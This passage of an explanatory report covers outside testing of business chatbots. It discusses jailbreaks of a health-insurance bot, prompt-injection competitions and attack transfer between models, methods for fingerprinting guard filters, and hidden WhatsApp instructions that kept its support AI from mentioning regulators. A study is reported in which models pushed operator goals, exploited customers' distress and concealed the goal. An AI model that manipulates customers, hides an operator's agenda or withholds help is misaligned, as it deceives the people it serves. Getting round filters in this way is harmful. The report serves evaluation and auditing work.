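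The largest difference is that a WhatsApp customer cannot alter the conversation history, as visitors to some websites can. The 73% disclosure rate therefore does not apply to WhatsApp bots, and neither do the altered-history rows of the replication. For a messaging bot, the closest figure from live testing is the 1% of bots (about three in 300) that disclosed their instructions when the researchers simply asked. The replication showed that a more determined user could succeed more often, at least against a loosely worded system prompt.

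## Case reports: failures and hidden instructions found from outside

Surveys show how common a feature is among many bots but rarely explain what one bot did and why. Case reports do, though most concern assistants that the messaging platforms run themselves. In the best-documented recent case, the researchers didn't need to message the bot.

### Instructions in WhatsApp's help pages

In October 2026 the data-deletion company Redact found instructions for an AI in the code of WhatsApp's public help pages. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, by Redact's founder (Saltman, 2026), reports that the company noticed the first ones on 8 October. Redact then read and saved all 545 pages that the help centre links to. Eighty of them contained a total of 102 blocks of text that browsers received but never displayed.

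Most of the blocks were routine, but two were much harder to defend. The routine ones clarified words that people confuse, matched questions to the right page or described paid plans, and one barred the chatbot from suggesting that a user enter a false age.

The first was on the page about deleting an account, which people can do only inside the app, on their main phone and with a working number. Anyone who has lost the phone or the number has to wait for WhatsApp to delete the account, generally after 120 days without use, or 365 days in the United States. In the hidden text, WhatsApp instructed the AI to explain this and not to recommend contacting a data protection authority or any other regulator. It also told the AI not to suggest that WhatsApp could delete the account manually, or that the person could use another phone with an active number.

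Under the second block, once a user mentioned a lawyer, a lawsuit or a court, the AI was not to cite privacy laws such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, even if the user had brought them up. Yet The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) points out that WhatsApp's privacy policy for Europe states that users may complain to the Irish Data Protection Commission.

WhatsApp told WIRED that the notes were meant for its support chatbot, which people reach by messaging WhatsApp Support. It said that a bug, since fixed, had put them on the pages, and that it wanted its support bots "not to offer legal advice". That is a reasonable explanation for much of the second block but a poor one for the first, because telling a locked-out user that a regulator exists is not really legal advice.

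Redact sells software for deleting personal data, so it gains from publicity about accounts that people cannot delete, but the evidence doesn't depend on its word. The Internet Archive's copy of the deletion page from 9 October contains the notes, and its copy from 18 October doesn't. WIRED's journalists checked the archived code, according to InternetUA's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026), and WhatsApp acknowledged that the text was its own.

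Nobody outside WhatsApp knows whether the chatbot followed the notes, because Redact read the notes but not the chatbot's answers. WhatsApp described a bug that exposed the notes, so the fix may have hidden them from the public without removing them from what the chatbot receives.

Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals*, reports that the hidden text sat near a page element with "LLMInclude" in its name. This suggests that WhatsApp's software added the text to a help page whenever it passed that page to the model. If so, a tester who had obtained the bot's entire system prompt would still have missed the text, because it reached the model with a retrieved document. The text would also have affected only the conversations in which the software retrieved that page. A pharmacy could add similar text to its page on refunds, and a tester who asked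 only about opening hours would see no sign of it.

### A health insurance chatbot tested under contract

A bot's owner can authorise much more intrusive testing. In *Unmasking Harmful Content in a Healthcare Chatbot*, Wallace describes a test for a client of Synack, a security company that assigns outside researchers to examine its customers' systems. The bot was on a healthcare company's web platform and answered questions about the cost and coverage of a health insurance plan.

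Wallace used published jailbreak methods to get the bot to describe weapons and illegal drugs. He found no way to reach customers' records, the company's databases or its operating system. He reported the result through Synack as a risk to the client's reputation, but does not say how the client responded or whether it changed the bot.

The harmful answers prove that the bot could produce them. The finding about customer data is weaker, because it shows only that one tester did not access any. His understanding of the bot's tools came partly from the bot's own description, which may have been incomplete.

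Wallace suspected a keyword filter, partly because one of his messages sometimes worked and sometimes failed. Random sampling by the model explains this inconsistency at least as well, since a fixed list of forbidden words would treat the same message the same way every time. One later success gave the filter theory weak support. He attributed some blank replies to conflicting instructions, but a filter that deleted the model's answer would have looked the same to him. He could probably have answered both questions from the client's logs, but he does not mention consulting them, although he had the client's permission to test.

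### Tests by journalists and watchdogs

Journalists and campaign groups usually test without the operator's cooperation. On messaging apps, they have mostly tested Meta AI and My AI, Snapchat's built-in assistant. There appears to be no comparable press or watchdog test of another company's bot on WhatsApp or Telegram.

Common Sense Media (2025), an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, tested Meta AI in its own app and on Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook. The testers used accounts with teenagers' ages and held single exchanges and longer conversations. They worked with a mental health laboratory at Stanford Medicine, according to Torney (2025) in testimony to the US Senate. They found that the assistant discussed self-harm and ignored requests for support, and they saw consistent patterns of dangerous behaviour across the four apps. Common Sense Media advised that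 nobody under 18 should use it.

Meta faced criticism from several directions that year and announced what it called "temporary" measures. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that the company would train its models to avoid sexual flirtation with minors and descriptions of self-harm, and would stop minors from using custom bots that other people had built for sexual role play. The first measure changes the model and the second changes the software around it, so Meta seems to have found problems in both.

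Wall Street Journal reporters posed as users aged 13 to 17 and held hundreds of conversations with Meta's bots, some of which became sexually explicit. Meta called the testing "so manufactured it's hypothetical". It said sexual content made up 0.02% of the bots' replies to users under 18 over 30 days, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find*.

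Both accounts can be true. The Journal proved that the bots could have such conversations with users identified as minors, which takes only one genuine example. Its tests don't measure how often teenagers have them, because the reporters were deliberately testing the limits. Meta's figure measures frequency, but it counts replies rather than teenagers. At a rate of one reply in 5,000, up to 2% of teenagers who each received 100 replies in the month could have seen at least one sexual reply. The share would be lower if those replies were concentrated in a few long conversations. Outsiders also cannot check which replies Meta counted as sexual.

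The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN published a test with a more uniform design in March 2026. They set up accounts as 13-year-old boys and put 18 scenarios about planning violent attacks to ten chatbots, as described in Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Meta AI assisted in 97% of its replies, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. Only My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused more than half the time.

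If each of the ten bots gave the same share of the 720 replies, 97% is about 70 of Meta AI's 72. Meta AI and My AI faced the same scenarios, so comparing them is more meaningful than comparing results from two separate investigations. But the results don't show how often either bot helps with violence in ordinary use, since few teenagers ask such questions.

Two secondhand reports disagree about what an 80% figure measures. According to The New Republic's *AI Chatbots Are Unleashing Violence Among Kids*, the bots supported violence 80% of the time on average. A summary by Better Internet for Kids (2026), a site run for the European Commission, reports that 80% of the chatbots assisted in more than half of their tests. The magazine probably mistook a share of bots for a share of replies.

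Meta told CNN it had made a "fix" but did not specify it, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Ai chatbots investigation help teens plan violence* (2026), a repost of an article from The Verge. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether Meta retrained the model, rewrote its instructions or added a filter. This matters less to the public than it would with a third-party bot, because Meta runs the app, the assistant and the model, so it is responsible whichever one failed. If a pharmacy's third-party assistant gives dangerous advice, the fault may lie with the pharmacy, its bot-building service or the model provider, and only one of them may be able to fix it.

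### Which layer produced the reply

In June 2025, WhatsApp's AI helper gave a stranger's mobile number to a man who had asked for a rail company's helpline, according to The Guardian's *'It's terrifying': WhatsApp AI helper mistakenly shares user's number* (2025). The model could have made up a number that happened to belong to someone, or taken it from a web page the software had retrieved or from private data it should never have received.

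Repeating the question and searching for the number can help distinguish these explanations. A made-up number would probably change if several people asked the same question in new chats, while a retrieved number should appear on a public page. If the assistant kept giving the same number and it appeared nowhere in public, it would be more plausible that the number came from private data. The wrong number alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and neither does the assistant's own account, because the same model generated it.

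Refusals need the same treatment. Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy's assistant whether a cold remedy is safe with blood-pressure tablets, and it replies, "I can't help with that here."

| Possible source | What a tester would expect to find | What could mislead the tester |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training | The wording varies, and other bots on the same model also decline | A low temperature can make the wording almost constant |
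| The system prompt | The bot also declines harmless requests outside its subject, such as a poem | A filter that checks the subject would have the same effect |
| A keyword filter | The same sentence appears whenever the remedy's name does, even in a question about a delivery | The system prompt may dictate the sentence |
| A retrieved document | The answer matches a page on the pharmacy's website and changes when the page does | The document may be private |
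| A member of staff | The reply is slow, differs in style and comes only in working hours | Software can delay replies, and staff can paste in standard ones |

Repeating the question gives limited evidence of whether a refusal comes from a filter or a system prompt. A tester might start by thinking the two equally likely, then ask five times and get the same sentence each time. A filter would almost always repeat its sentence. If a quarter of system prompts also dictate an exact refusal, and the rest produce varied wording, the probability of a filter rises from 50% to 80%. Another fifty identical replies would barely change that, because a system prompt that dictates the refusal would also produce the same sentence each time. Asking once whether an order for the same remedy has arrived can be more useful than those fifty repeats, because a normal answer would make a filter that blocks the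 remedy's name unlikely.

A bot's output sometimes includes a clue about where an answer came from. One answer from the health insurance chatbot that Wallace tested came with a notice that the bot had looked at no data except the conversation. If the notice was accurate, that answer did not come from a retrieved document.

Developers have better clues because they can often query the layers separately. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat passages from Wikipedia on 421 social issues. They also sent the passages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a filter that developers can use without a chatbot. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. Some refusals arrived as ordinary text and others as error codes, which can help distinguish a model's refusal from a filter's. On WhatsApp, the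 operator's software may turn both into the same apology.

Dai and colleagues repeated the audit every two weeks and detected changes the companies had not announced. In early September 2025, for example, GPT-5 began refusing some passages about medication abortion. If the pharmacy's assistant ran on GPT-5 and started declining questions on that subject in the same week, OpenAI's change could have been the cause.

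### Recognising a filter from outside

Most production systems filter messages with separate models, called guard models or guardrails, according to *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026).

In *Peering Behind the Shield*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether an outsider could recognise a particular guard model from a bot's refusals. They chose four publicly downloadable candidates, WildGuard and three versions of LlamaGuard. They built 11 bots on Llama 3.1 and 11 on GPT-4o. In each set, one bot had no guard model and each of the others had a different one. For every bot, the method correctly determined whether each candidate was present, both when the guard checked incoming messages and when it checked replies. It was also right for all 36 bots in a further test that combined different guards, or none, at the two positions.

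The method first measures the share of test messages that the candidate guard rejects, *r*ₜ, and then the share that the bot refuses, *r*. The match score is (min(*r*, *r*ₜ) / *r*ₜ)², and a score above 0.5 counts as a match. A bot therefore matches if it refuses messages more than about 71% as often as the guard rejects them.

Related guards are hard to tell apart, as related models are in model fingerprinting. Two guards that other developers had derived from LlamaGuard scored 1.00 and 0.81 on the test for LlamaGuard. Yang and colleagues counted derivatives as correct matches, so these scores did not reduce the accuracy. When the guard checked replies, LlamaGuard 3 scored 0.44 on the test for LlamaGuard 2, which was close to a false match.

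If the pharmacy's system prompt made its assistant decline everything except questions about branches and orders, the assistant would probably refuse nearly all the test messages. Its refusal rate would then be at least as high as any guard's, so the formula would give every candidate a score of 1. A tester who tried only WildGuard would report that the pharmacy used it, while a careful tester who tried four guards would notice that they all matched and conclude that something else was causing the refusals.

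Yang and colleagues also tested only downloadable guard models. They excluded keyword rules, general models instructed to act as filters through an API, and companies' private filters. An outsider cannot tell whether the pharmacy uses one of these. The perfect scores show that some filters leave a recognisable pattern in a laboratory, but the study included no live services.

### Detecting an operator's hidden sales goal

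An operator may also want its bot to steer customers. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) describes an airline customer short of money who must choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

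The researchers wrote 540 everyday scenarios of this kind, each with two options, and tried them on 15 models. They first recorded which option a model clearly preferred, then made the other option the operator's goal, so they could attribute a rise in recommendations for it to the instruction. In each message, the fictional customer disclosed a difficulty, such as anxiety or lack of money, or stated the opposite. Two other language models labelled the 619,600 replies. Where two human annotators agreed on a label, the label those models agreed on matched theirs 96% of the time.

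Fourteen of the 15 models pursued the operator's goal. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, did so in at most 2.1% of replies. For the nine open-weight models, the rate depended heavily on the wording of the instruction.

| Instruction in the system prompt | Replies that pushed the operator's option |
|---|---|
| No goal | 13.9% |
| A goal, stated plainly | 54.1% |
| The goal, described as approved company policy | 62.5% |
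| The goal, with points for success | 69.3% |
| The goal, with an order to conceal it | 26.2% |

Twelve models also used a customer's distress or lack of money as an argument for the operator's option. To measure this, Jiang and colleagues compared customers who said money was tight with otherwise identical customers who said it wasn't, and subtracted any difference that existed when the model had no goal. In the nine downloadable models, a plainly stated goal raised this kind of exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who were short of money than for the others.

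An outsider sees only the conversation, so the researchers trained classifiers to recognise exploitation from the text. The test replies all pushed an option, and half were exploitative. The best classifier was right 79% of the time when given only the reply and 83% when also given the customer's message. General-purpose models without this training averaged at most 62%. Exploitation may be much rarer in real conversations. If one in ten such replies were exploitative, and the classifier misjudged 17% of both exploitative and non-exploitative replies, only about 35% of the replies it flagged would be exploitative. The classifier could still help a consumer agency decide which complaints to read first.

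It is harder to show that the operator was responsible, because models sometimes push an option without any instruction. Jiang and colleagues tested how well classifiers could tell the difference, using AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen push that an operator caused than to one that arose without instruction. An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing. The classifiers reached 94.9% when the operator had stated the goal plainly to the downloadable models. When the instructions also told the models to hide the goal, AUROC fell to 61.2% for those models and was 53.3% for the commercial ones, which were not used to train the classifiers. Two human annotators did little better, correctly judging 56% and 66% of 50 replies from the concealed condition.

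Adding concealed goals to the training examples raised the score for commercial models from 53.3% to 84.3%. An auditor who expects concealment can therefore do much better, but a new way of hiding the goal still lowers accuracy.

The study covers single replies in English to invented questions, and the operator's goal always went against the model's own preference. The results would not apply if the pharmacy told its assistant to sell an own-brand remedy that the model would have recommended anyway. The classifiers are also designed to detect replies that push an option, whereas WhatsApp's notes on account deletion worked by omission. A classifier would not flag a polite, accurate reply about waiting periods.

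## Comparisons of the same model across interfaces, copies and dates

Most of the results so far come from tests of website bots, chatbots that researchers built themselves, and models accessed through APIs, rather than the system a WhatsApp customer writes to. Anyone who applies those results to the pharmacy's assistant assumes that the change of system makes little difference, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested that assumption.

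How far a result applies to another bot depends partly on whether it is a single failure or a failure rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls one genuine failure an "existence proof". It gives a tester a reason to look for the same fault in another bot, but proves nothing about that bot. A failure rate measured on one system can describe a second system only if the two are alike in whatever causes the failures.

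### From the API to the provider's own chat app

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions to seven systems through both the provider's API and its chat website. The systems were GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash in its fast and thinking modes.

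The researchers took their questions from nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Six covered general abilities such as school mathematics and common sense, and the researchers used a shortened version of these with 858 questions. They added 200 questions on social bias, 200 on factual knowledge and 100 pairs on sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. They ran everything five times between March and May 2026. They put each question into a new chat in a fresh browser, with personalisation off, and sent it through both routes within seconds, so earlier messages and model updates can't explain much of the difference.

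Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the chat app, with a standard error of 1.1. All seven systems did worse in the app, by 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) to 4.6 points (GPT-5.4 Thinking). For scale, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 differed by an average of 4.5 points through the API.

Some individual gaps were much larger. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better on sycophancy through the API than in the chat app, and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 19 points better on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. In other combinations the chat app did better, so a tester cannot estimate its score by subtracting three points from the API score.

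Rankings carried over only when the systems' scores were far apart. Wang and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when both routes put the systems in the same order and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.52. It was 0.96 on factual knowledge, where scores ran from about 12% to 63%, but 0.11 on a general test where every system scored between about 92% and 96%. A pharmacy can use an API test to find out which models know far more than others, but the test is close to useless for choosing between two good ones.

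The chat apps were also less consistent. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% in the app. Results differed about two-thirds more often in the app, so a tester using a chat window needs more repeats to reach the same precision.

The researchers then tried to make the API behave like the app. For five of the systems, they added system prompts that others had published, some of which may be incomplete or out of date. The API's consistency fell to 95.4%, close to the app's level, but the accuracy gap barely changed, from 6.5 to 6.4 points. These gaps are larger than the 3.4-point average because they count the size of each difference regardless of whether the app or the API did better. Changing the sampling settings did not significantly affect accuracy in any of eight tests, and changing the amount of reasoning significantly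 affected it in only one of eight.

The rest of the gap could come from filters, routing between models, unpublished parts of the system prompt, or differences between the models themselves. Wang and colleagues matched each app to the API model with the closest name, but providers do not confirm that the app and the API run the same version. The study therefore shows that an API score is an unreliable guide to the app, but not that the app's software makes an identical model worse.

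Tests that use single questions may understate the difference, because each reply in a long conversation affects the next. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 20-turn conversations with another model, Kimi K2, which played a user with delusional or conspiratorial beliefs. The study used 14 opening messages, two models and two routes, for 56 conversations and 1,120 replies. Two research assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as referring the user to outside help.

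GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the ChatGPT app. In the app, it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often as through the API. GPT-5 differed less between the two and behaved somewhat better through the API. Someone who used only the API would therefore have overestimated the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in the app. Even there, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5.

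OpenAI's documentation presents these two API models as a way to evaluate what people get in ChatGPT, so results from the API should have transferred easily. But the sizes of the differences are uncertain. Each combination of model and route had only 14 conversations, and the two graders' overall scores correlated at 0.52, which is moderate agreement. The factor of 40 may be based on very few referrals through the API. The main results held whichever grader the researchers used, including a GPT-5 model that graded the same replies.

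A smaller comparison agrees with the GPT-5 result. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to seven models through both the API and the consumer app, and the API versions scored as less hostile. One might expect the opposite, since consumer apps seem likely to have stricter safety limits.

None of these studies included a messaging bot, and neither the ChatGPT website nor the bare API matches the pharmacy's assistant exactly. The assistant probably calls a model through an API, without the additions OpenAI makes on the ChatGPT website. It also has the pharmacy's own instructions, documents and filters, which tests of the bare API leave out. If a provider's additions to its own model can shift a score by several points, or double the amount of harmful behaviour in a long conversation, a pharmacy's additions could plausibly do as much.

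### From a copy to the live bot

A tester can try to include those additions by building a copy of the bot, using an API to give the bot's presumed system prompt to its presumed model. The tester can then run thousands of trials, each with an empty history, at no cost to the pharmacy.

Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, set out four questions to settle before building one:

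1. Does the tester have the resources to test the real bot? If so, a copy is probably unnecessary.
2. Does the tester know which model the bot uses, and can they query that model through an API?
3. Does the tester know the system prompt? If the answer to this question or the previous one is no, the copy is unlikely to resemble the bot closely, and results from it may mean little.
4. Does the bot rely on filters or other outside components, and can the tester reproduce them? If not, the copy may still be useful, but the tester should ignore any behaviour that those components control.

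Khanmigo, Khan Academy's chatbot tutor, uses a calculator for numerical problems, so a tester whose copy has no calculator should disregard the copy's arithmetic mistakes.

An outsider testing the pharmacy's assistant would usually be unable to establish which model it uses or what instructions it was given. The tester would have to infer the model by fingerprinting, which is error-prone, and only about 1% of the website bots that Kaya and colleagues tested revealed their instructions when simply asked. A tester with the pharmacy's permission can ask the pharmacy for both. The tester can then also change one component of the copy at a time to see which one causes a fault, as Harvey and colleagues also suggest. This is impossible on a live bot.

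Even a well-made copy of a chatbot needs to be checked against the original. Harvey and colleagues ask for at least a small manual test in which the tester sends the same messages to the copy and the live bot. The tester then measures how similar the replies are in meaning, or how often both replies get the same quality rating.

The researchers compared Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, with a copy that ran on GPT-4o mini. Rufus was a poor candidate by their own criteria, because Amazon built the model itself and keeps the system prompt private. The copy used a prompt from a public collection that the researchers could not verify. They typed 720 questions into the Amazon app by hand, and gave the copy the same questions and 900 more. The questions were in six varieties of English, with and without capitals, punctuation and typing errors.

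The comparison measured only whether a reply was unsure, meaning the bot asked for clarification or claimed not to have some information. Rufus and the copy agreed on more than 90% of identical questions. Both were unsure more often when the question was in a less privileged dialect.

Agreement of 90% is surprisingly good for a copy that ran on the wrong model, but its significance depends on how often the bots were unsure. If each bot was unsure about 5% of questions, independently of the other, they would still agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. If each was unsure about 20%, independent bots would agree only 68% of the time, and 90% agreement would be strong evidence that the two were similar. A tester should therefore report how many questions made both bots unsure and how many made only one unsure, as well as the overall agreement.

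The copy of Rufus had no access to Amazon's products, so the researchers could not judge whether its answers were correct, and it could not have revealed Rufus's worst fault. The real Rufus was wrong in 6 of 108 cases (6%) when asked product questions phrased like "Is this jacket machine washable?" When the question left out "is", as speakers of African American English and Singaporean English often do, it was wrong in 25 of 36 cases (69%) because it searched for other products instead. A copy of the pharmacy's assistant without its order lookup would miss any similar fault in how the bot decides to use that tool.

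### Thirty trials on a copy and thirty on the live bot

Suppose a pharmacy gives a tester its chatbot's system prompt and the name of its model, and the tester uses them to build a copy. The prompt tells the assistant to leave questions about doses to a pharmacist. The copy answers them anyway in 3 of 30 trials, and the live bot does so in 0 of 30. This difference is not enough to show that the pharmacy has a filter that the copy lacks.

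The numbers are too small for that. Three failures in 30 is a rate of 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 27%. No failures in 30 does not mean a rate of zero either. A bot with a true failure rate *p* gets through 30 independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is 9.5%. The upper limit for the live bot is therefore about 10%. (A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials.)

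When the copy fails 3 of 30 trials and the live bot fails none of 30, Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.24. If both had the same failure rate, the three failures would be equally likely to fall on any of the 60 trials. The probability that all three fall on the copy would then be 30/60 × 29/59 × 28/58, or about 0.12. The two-sided p-value is twice this because all three falling on the live bot would be just as extreme. With no failures on the live bot, the copy would have to fail at least six of its 30 trials to bring the p-value below 5%.

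The data do not show whether the copy and the live bot fail at different rates. Both could fail 5% of the time, or the copy could fail 25% of the time and the live bot never. A tester who writes that the copy "matched" the live bot because the test found no significant difference is claiming more than the data support.

More trials would help, but many are needed. If the true rates were 10% and 2%, the tester would need roughly 160 trials on each system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Showing that the live bot fails less than 1% of the time would take about 300 trials without a failure. An easier improvement is to run many more trials on the copy, where they disturb nobody. If the copy failed in 10% of 3,000 trials, a live bot with the same failure rate would have only a 4% chance of getting through 30 trials without failing, so 30 trials without a failure would be at least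 some evidence of a difference.

These calculations assume independent trials, so thirty questions in one WhatsApp thread may give the tester less information than the number 30 suggests.

The two figures must also measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a published comparison of two methods for getting around a model's safety training. One method got 392 tries at each request and counted as successful if any of them worked, while the other got only one try. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the first method would have looked better even if it had no merit. Testers can easily make the same mistake with a copy of a bot, because they can query it many times with little effort. A copy that fails in 10% of replies has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten tries. If testers ask the live bot each question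 only once, it will fail 10% of the time, and two identical systems will appear very different.

Errors by the judge, whether a person or a program, can also make reported failure rates differ. Let α be a bot's true failure rate, *t* the share of real failures that the judge catches, and *f* the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flags. The expected reported rate is *t*α + *f*(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge correctly classifies 80% of replies from each. On the first system, the judge catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of acceptable replies, so the reported rate is 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the reported rate is 60%.

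The judge's false-positive rate, *f*, matters most when failures are rare. If neither the copy nor the live bot ever gave dosage advice, but an automatic judge wrongly flagged a tenth of the copy's wordier replies, the copy would be expected to show 3 failures in 30 replies. With so few flagged replies, the tester can read them all.

### From one model to another

Testers often do not know which model a bot runs on, so it would be useful if a weakness in one model implied the same weakness in others. The largest body of evidence comes from two public competitions in which people tried to make AI agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios, and more than 62,000 succeeded. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt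 Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the other, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates in that competition ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Every model in both competitions failed at least some of the time. Failure rates were lower in the second competition, but its rules generally counted an attack as successful only if the agent's final reply also hid it from the user, so the lower rates are not evidence that models had improved.

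To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded on at least one model and ran them again on 15 models. The share that worked ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at rates of 44% to 81% on every other model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models, but only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and none worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 2025 competition also found that attacks on robust models transferred best.

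Testers who find a failure on a robust model therefore have good reason to suspect weaker ones, but they can infer little in the other direction. The figures probably overstate transfer somewhat, because competitors could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on the next. Some of the 44 attacks may have been refined on several models before they worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

An attack that succeeded once may fail the next time, even on the same model. At least half of the attacks worked again when rerun on the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten. Transfer rates to other models should be compared with that figure, not with 100%. An attack that works half the time on its original model and a quarter of the time on another is half as effective on the second. Similarly, one failed attempt on a live bot doesn't disprove a laboratory finding. If a fault appears in half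 of all attempts, even three tries will all miss it about one time in eight.

Related models tend to share weaknesses. In the 2025 competition, Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had similar patterns of failure, as did GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. But a newer version can be much more robust. The rerun attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Part of that drop occurred because some of the attacks had been selected for beating Gemini 2.5 Pro and none for beating Gemini 3 Pro.

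Attacks optimised by software against one model seem to transfer less well to other models than attacks written by people. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) optimised attacks on the small model Qwen3-4B and tested them on seven other models, using 20 tasks where the attacks had already worked.

| Model attacked | Attacks optimised for one task | Attacks optimised for general use |
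|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the original) | 61% | 48% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 8% |

Attacks written by people transferred between different companies' models much more easily than attacks generated by an optimiser. In the 2026 competition, one group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. A likely reason is that people exploit how models in general follow instructions, while an optimiser also exploits quirks of one model's training.

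Both competitions used agents with tools and simulated data, which limits how far their results apply to a shop's chatbot. In the 2025 competition, attempts made directly in the conversation succeeded 5.7% of the time, compared with 27.1% for those hidden in outside material such as documents. A customer who only types messages to the pharmacy's assistant can make only direct attempts. In the 2026 competition, attackers could read the conversation so far and knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind.

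### From one date to another

Test results can become outdated even if nobody announces a change to the model. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 through the API with August results from another project, SpiralBench, which had used the same 14 opening messages. Harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one in August, but by October the ratio had roughly reversed. GPT-4o behaved roughly the same on both dates, which makes it less likely that a difference between the two projects explains the reversal. The model's API name was gpt-5-chat-latest, and "latest" suggests that OpenAI may replace the model the name refers to.

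In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for changes on a larger scale. They monitored 189 endpoints (each is one model served by one company) for more than four months. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the API returned for the first token of the reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so they compared each day's average with the next day's and flagged only very large jumps.

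They found 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints from seven companies. Of these, 34 affected models that anyone can download, which users might expect to be the most stable. Nobody has confirmed the changes. Two companies did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and some of the suspected changes may have made little difference to the models' replies.

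The average is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes come at a steady rate, the probability of at least one in *y* years is 1 − e^(−0.86*y*), which is about 7% for a month and 35% for six months. But rates differed widely between companies. Fireworks had 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, while OpenAI had none on 19 endpoints, one of which served a dated version of GPT-4o. A pharmacy that stays on a dated version from a stable provider can rely on an old test for longer than one that always uses the latest model.

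WhatsApp customers cannot see token probabilities, but a tester can look for changes using only the replies. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that regularly sends the same set of questions and tests whether the spread of answers has shifted. In controlled trials, it detected changes of model, version, compression and settings. On live services, the same model behaved differently from one hosting company to another, and some companies kept it more stable than others. A copy of the pharmacy's bot may therefore be inaccurate even if it uses the right model, because the two may have different hosts.

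A tester can apply a simpler version of this idea to a messaging bot by asking a few harmless questions at the start of the test and repeating them at the end. Ten questions would reveal only large changes, such as a new system prompt or a switch to a very different model. The operator is as likely as the provider to have made such a change. The seller of one of the Telegram bots that Simonovich studied rewrote the bot's instructions within days. Chauvin and colleagues report that modified system prompts reached users of Grok on X three times in 2025, and that xAI attributed two of the incidents to employees and one to a faulty update.

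### From one language to another

A pharmacy's customers may write in several languages, but most of the studies above used only English. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) measured how often Microsoft's Copilot blocked questions about the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections, by looking for stock refusals that appeared to come from a filter. They translated 100 questions into nine languages besides English, had native speakers check the translations, and asked each question twice in each of the ten languages, for 2,000 queries.

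| Election | Highest share of questions blocked | Lowest share of questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament | English, 93% | Greek, 23% |
| US presidency | English, 96% | German, 20% |

Each figure comes from 100 queries, so the gaps are too large to be due to chance. The number of speakers doesn't explain them well, since Copilot blocked fewer questions in German than in Polish, which has fewer speakers. A tester who asked only in English would have concluded that Copilot almost never discussed the elections, even though it answered most questions in German and Greek.

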